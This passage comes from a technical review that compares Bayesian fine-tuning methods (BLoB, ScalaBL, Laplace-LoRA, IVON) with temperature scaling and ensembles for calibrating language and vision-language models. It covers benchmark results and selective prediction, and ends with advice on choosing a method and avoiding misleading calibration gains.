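When there is little room to improve accuracy, the methods differ mainly in confidence, which a single temperature can often correct. On OpenBookQA, all nine versions of Qwen3-8B answered about 92% of questions correctly. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.056 to 0.033 and NLL from 0.350 to 0.221. BLoB reached an ECE of 0.033 and an NLL of 0.217, and ScalaBL reached 0.026 and 0.210. The differences among these three methods are about as large as those between repeated runs of one method.

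The untrained model's 38.7% on Circuit Logic is worse than guessing, since the task has only two possible answers. A model would get the same score by always giving the rarer answer. Several poorly performing models in the benchmark scored exactly 61.3%, apparently by always giving the more common one. Measured from that baseline, the improvement is closer to 23 points than 45.

More room for improvement on a task did not by itself favour Bayesian methods. After ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from SymbolicRegressionQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had little overconfidence left to correct. Its ECE was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for BLoB and 0.026 for ScalaBL.

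### How much training data is enough

WinoGrande has training sets of several sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and a single set of test questions. Samplawski and colleagues used these sets to vary only the amount of training data for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure and method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary LoRA | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| ECE, temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
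| ECE, BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| NLL, ordinary LoRA | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| NLL, temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| NLL, BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

BLoB had a large advantage over ordinary LoRA with 160 examples, but almost none with 10,234. It had lower ECE than temperature scaling at every dataset size tested, but better NLL only with 2,558 or more examples.

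The temperature scaling results are hard to interpret because one flaw in the experiment favours the method and another counts against it. The held-out set for fitting the temperature had 30,164 labelled questions, 188 times as many as the smallest training set, and anyone with that many labels would train on them. But the held-out questions also seem to differ from the test questions. A very high temperature gives both options a probability of 50%, for an NLL of 0.693, so the best temperature for the test questions could not do worse than that. Yet temperature scaling gave Qwen3-0.6B an NLL of 0.726 with 640 training examples, and with the largest training set it raised the model's NLL from 0.700 to 0.750. Either the held-out questions were easier or the search for the temperature failed, so a well-fitted temperature might have done better than the results in the table.

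MathVerse is a better case for Bayesian fine-tuning because the training set is small and the model starts out weak. ScalaBL answered 58.4% of questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, because it doesn't change which answer the model ranks first. ScalaBL had a slightly better NLL than temperature scaling (1.07 against 1.14) but a worse ECE (0.153 against 0.097). An ensemble of ten adapters reached a similar accuracy, 57.1%, but needed ten training runs.

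### Harder questions and noisy scans

Samplawski and colleagues tested the methods on unfamiliar material by training Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA and then giving it MMLU questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The last two columns show averages across the five subjects.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, MMLU | NLL, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.056 | 0.218 | 1.24 |
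| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.77 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.80 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.81 |

Temperature scaling had the best NLL, even though the temperature came from OpenBookQA. In the similar test by Lin and colleagues, a Bayesian adapter had a small lead over temperature scaling on unfamiliar subjects. The two results differ, so the adapter's lead does not seem dependable.

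Laplace-LoRA's low ECE on MMLU may be due more to general underconfidence than to detecting unfamiliar questions. It was badly underconfident on ARC-Challenge, where its ECE was 0.429 with 87.9% of answers right, as it had been with Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy. A method with low confidence on all questions will look better calibrated on harder ones, because its accuracy falls closer to its confidence.

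The medical test added random noise to the scans in SLAKE, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Every method's accuracy fell sharply. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling again did about as well as those four. The test measured uncertainty by the average entropy of wrong answers, which also rises if a method becomes less confident about everything.

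### Prediction time and choosing what to label

A training run typically took 5 to 20 minutes, so most of the extra computation for a Bayesian adapter happens later, each time the model makes a prediction. The sampling methods ran at similar speeds with ten passes per prediction. They need no more memory than ordinary LoRA because the passes run one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids the ten passes, but its memory use grew steeply with model size.

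The strongest results for Bayesian adapters came from active learning, in which people use the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with 10 labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round they trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled questions and added labels for the 10 highest-scoring ones. The score was the entropy of the prediction for ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling, but for the Bayesian methods it was only the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between draws, which more data can reduce.

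All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better NLL than the single-setting methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. The better-scoring Bayesian methods may have selected more useful questions, or they may have overfitted less on so few examples. Training each method on randomly chosen questions as well would distinguish between these explanations.

### Better abstention on questions about images

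A lower ECE is useful only if it improves decisions. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* tested this by letting models decline questions about photographs. The main measure is coverage at 1% error, which is the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping errors to 1% of the answers it gives. BEiT-3 large answers about 79% of the questions correctly, so with perfect confidence scores its coverage would also be about 79%.

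| Method for BEiT-3 large | Passes | Coverage at 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 32.2% |
| AdamW with vector scaling | 1 | 34.5% |
| AdamW with Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 34.5% |
| IVON, means only | 1 | 35.4% |
| IVON, average of draws | 64 | 36.0% |
| IVON, average minus standard deviation | 64 | 37.1% |
| Ensemble of three AdamW models | 3 | 37.0% |
| AdamW with a trained selector | 1 | 39.5% |

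Vector scaling learns a separate adjustment for each possible answer. It was necessary because these models compute each answer's probability independently, and a single temperature would leave the order of the confidences unchanged.

Subtracting the standard deviation penalises answers whose probability varies between draws. Suppose two answers have an average probability of 0.97, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for one and 0.10 for the other. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.87, so the model declines the second answer first. The scores are too low to use as calibrated probabilities, but they work for ranking answers.

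IVON clearly improved on AdamW, but about two thirds of the gain remained when the model made a single pass using only the mean parameters. An ensemble of three ordinary models did about as well as 64 draws from one IVON model. The selector, a small network trained on top of the frozen model to judge its answers, did best. Its lead is partly due to a better underlying model, which was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.6% for plain AdamW. The selector cannot change the answers it judges, so it did not cause this difference in accuracy.

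IVON helped most when wrong answers were penalized heavily. At an error tolerance of 5%, coverage rose only from 63.2% to 64.7%. With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer and none for declining, the net score rose from 17.8 to 23.2. Under that penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 99%.

IVON also kept its lead over AdamW on harder questions that people had written to fool such models. When these made up a third of the test, coverage at 1% error was 15.8% for IVON and 11.0% for AdamW. When they made up two thirds, coverage fell to 6.5% for IVON and 2.6% for AdamW, so both models had to decline nearly every question.

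Results were more mixed on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. Coverage at 1% error was 41.1% for AdamW, 31.1% for IVON with means only and 49.2% for IVON with 64 draws, but an ensemble of three AdamW models reached 53.2%.

Coverage at a fixed error rate assumes that the right confidence threshold is already known, and in these tests it was found using the test answers. When the threshold for BEiT-3 large was set on separate data, a target error rate of 1% gave an actual rate of about 1.2% with either optimiser. Coverage at low error rates began to fall earlier in training than accuracy did, so coverage is the better guide to when to stop training a model that will be used with such a threshold.

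### Whether Bayesian methods are worth their cost

*Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) argues that large models need Bayesian deep learning. It opens with an example in which two assistants were asked whether a formula that represents sulphuric acid was "osmium tetroxide". Bing Chat said yes with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%. The example shows a need for better confidence estimates, but it doesn't show that Bayesian methods would provide them. Both assistants stated their confidence in words, and post-training can inflate such statements in every model drawn from a posterior.

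They argue more specifically that Bayesian models offer things a single best-fitting network lacks. A prior can bring in expert knowledge when data are scarce, as they often are in fine-tuning. A posterior can show which examples to label next and serve as the starting point for learning from new data. A decision-maker can also use the uncertainty about a prediction to decide whether to wait for more evidence. Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that their order carries no information, whereas a Bayesian model can represent dependence across time and place.

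Papamarkou and colleagues also say that Bayesian methods reduce the need to tune training settings. But in the experiments on image questions, IVON required more tuning than AdamW, mainly of its learning rate and starting curvature.

They concede that the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Laplace and variational approximations usually describe only one of the many separate regions of parameter settings that fit the data, while an ensemble can reach several. They say it is still an open question whether any Bayesian method that is practical to run can outperform ensembles.

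Researchers within the field have also replied critically. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, a report on a November 2024 seminar attended by several coauthors of the position paper, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues write that Bayesian deep learning often falls short of its promise. They add that researchers expect too much of it and overlook simpler tools such as rescaling and conformal prediction. The seminar's participants agreed that other methods can sometimes measure uncertainty too. They thought a more distinctive advantage of Bayesian methods was updating a model with new data without retraining it completely.

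Laurence Aitchison, one of the coauthors, argued at the seminar that pretraining doesn't need Bayesian methods. If a model sees each example only once, overfitting is not a concern, and maximum-likelihood training is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging. This is consistent with the good calibration of pretrained language models. Aitchison, who also worked on Laplace-LoRA, thought Bayesian methods were better suited to fine-tuning.

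The disagreement is largely about which situations matter most. If labelled examples resembling future inputs are available, temperature scaling achieves most of the calibration improvement that Bayesian methods offer, with far less computation. The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when training data are scarce, when the model's uncertainty is used to choose which examples to label, or when a system must answer only the questions it is most likely to get right. It also seems strong when no labels are available for future inputs, because a temperature fitted on old data may no longer be right. But without those labels, nobody can check the Bayesian model's calibration either.

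Fortuin and colleagues report that participants wanted benchmarks based on decisions and on learning from data that arrive over time. The active learning and abstention tests above partly meet this request.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice of method depends first on what you can access, because this rules out many methods. A Bayesian adapter requires the model's weights, and a Bayesian final layer requires its final vectors. Gaussian process attention requires training a new Transformer and often lost accuracy in reruns, so it is rarely a sensible first choice. The choice then depends on how much labelled data you have, how many passes you can run and how the inputs are likely to change.

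| Situation | Try first | Then consider |
|---|---|---|
| Only the generated text is available | Replace each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level | A model that provides token probabilities |
| Only the probabilities are available | Temperature scaling | Refitting the temperature on recent examples |
| About 10,000 training examples, one pass | Ordinary fine-tuning with temperature scaling | A trained selector or a Bayesian final layer |
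| Up to about 2,500 training examples, a weak starting model, ten passes | BLoB or ScalaBL | An ensemble of adapters |
| Very low tolerance for errors | A trained selector | An ensemble, or IVON with many draws |
| Inputs from a new, known source | A new temperature fitted on labels from that source | Retraining on the new source |
| Unfamiliar inputs of unknown kinds | An ensemble | A Bayesian final layer on a strong pretrained network |

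These data sizes come mainly from WinoGrande, so they are rough guides. For a dataset between these sizes, both ordinary fine-tuning and a Bayesian adapter are worth trying.

A system that acts only above a confidence threshold can run a single pass on every question and use ten more draws only for answers that clear the threshold. Averaging mostly lowers confidence, so answers that fall below the threshold on the first pass can go straight to a person. If 30% of answers clear it and get the ten extra draws, the average is four passes per question instead of ten.

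### Four checks against a false gain

**Report accuracy beside ECE and NLL.** The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues contains a striking example of what can go wrong otherwise. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B after training on 640 WinoGrande questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 57.4% | 0.401 | 3.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.4% | 0.135 | 0.73 |
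| BLoB | 50.1% | 0.016 | 0.69 |

BLoB has learned nothing useful, even though it has by far the best ECE and also the best NLL. Its accuracy of 50.1% is no better than tossing a coin, and its NLL of 0.69 is what a model gets by giving both options a probability of 50%. The accuracy and NLL of uniform guessing belong in any results table as a reference.

**Comparisons should include a tuned temperature.** For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, BLoB had an NLL of 0.258, which was 69% lower than ordinary LoRA's 0.833 but only 7% lower than temperature scaling's 0.277. The temperature should be fitted on examples that resemble the test examples and were used for neither training nor testing. If it makes the test NLL worse, as it sometimes did on WinoGrande, it is not a fair baseline.

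Calibration methods should be tested on shifted data, where they can make predictions worse. Circuit Logic, for example, can present the same problem as a formula or as a diagram. After Qwen3-4B was trained on formulas, temperature scaling slightly improved its NLL on new formulas, from 0.288 to 0.286, but the same temperature worsened its NLL on diagrams, from 0.773 to 0.848. The temperature was probably below 1, which would have raised the model's confidence on diagrams even though its accuracy there was 61%, compared with 84% on formulas.

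BLoB and TFB had better NLLs on the diagrams, 0.676 and 0.650, because they avoided confident mistakes, but neither had learned much about the diagrams. Always giving the more common answer a probability of 61.3% would score 0.667, which is slightly better than BLoB and slightly worse than TFB.

**Repeating the training with several seeds helps show whether a difference between methods is due to chance.** After Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,558 WinoGrande questions, the average NLL was 1.42 with ordinary LoRA and 1.13 with Monte Carlo dropout, an apparent improvement of 20%. But ordinary LoRA's NLL varied by about 0.55 between seeds, so the difference could easily be chance. BLoB's average NLL was 0.44 and varied by only 0.01, which was clearly better than either.

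Repeating training with different seeds does not reduce the uncertainty from a small test set, because every run is tested on the same questions. SLAKE has 358 test questions, so at 89% accuracy the standard error from the choice of questions alone is 1.7 percentage points.
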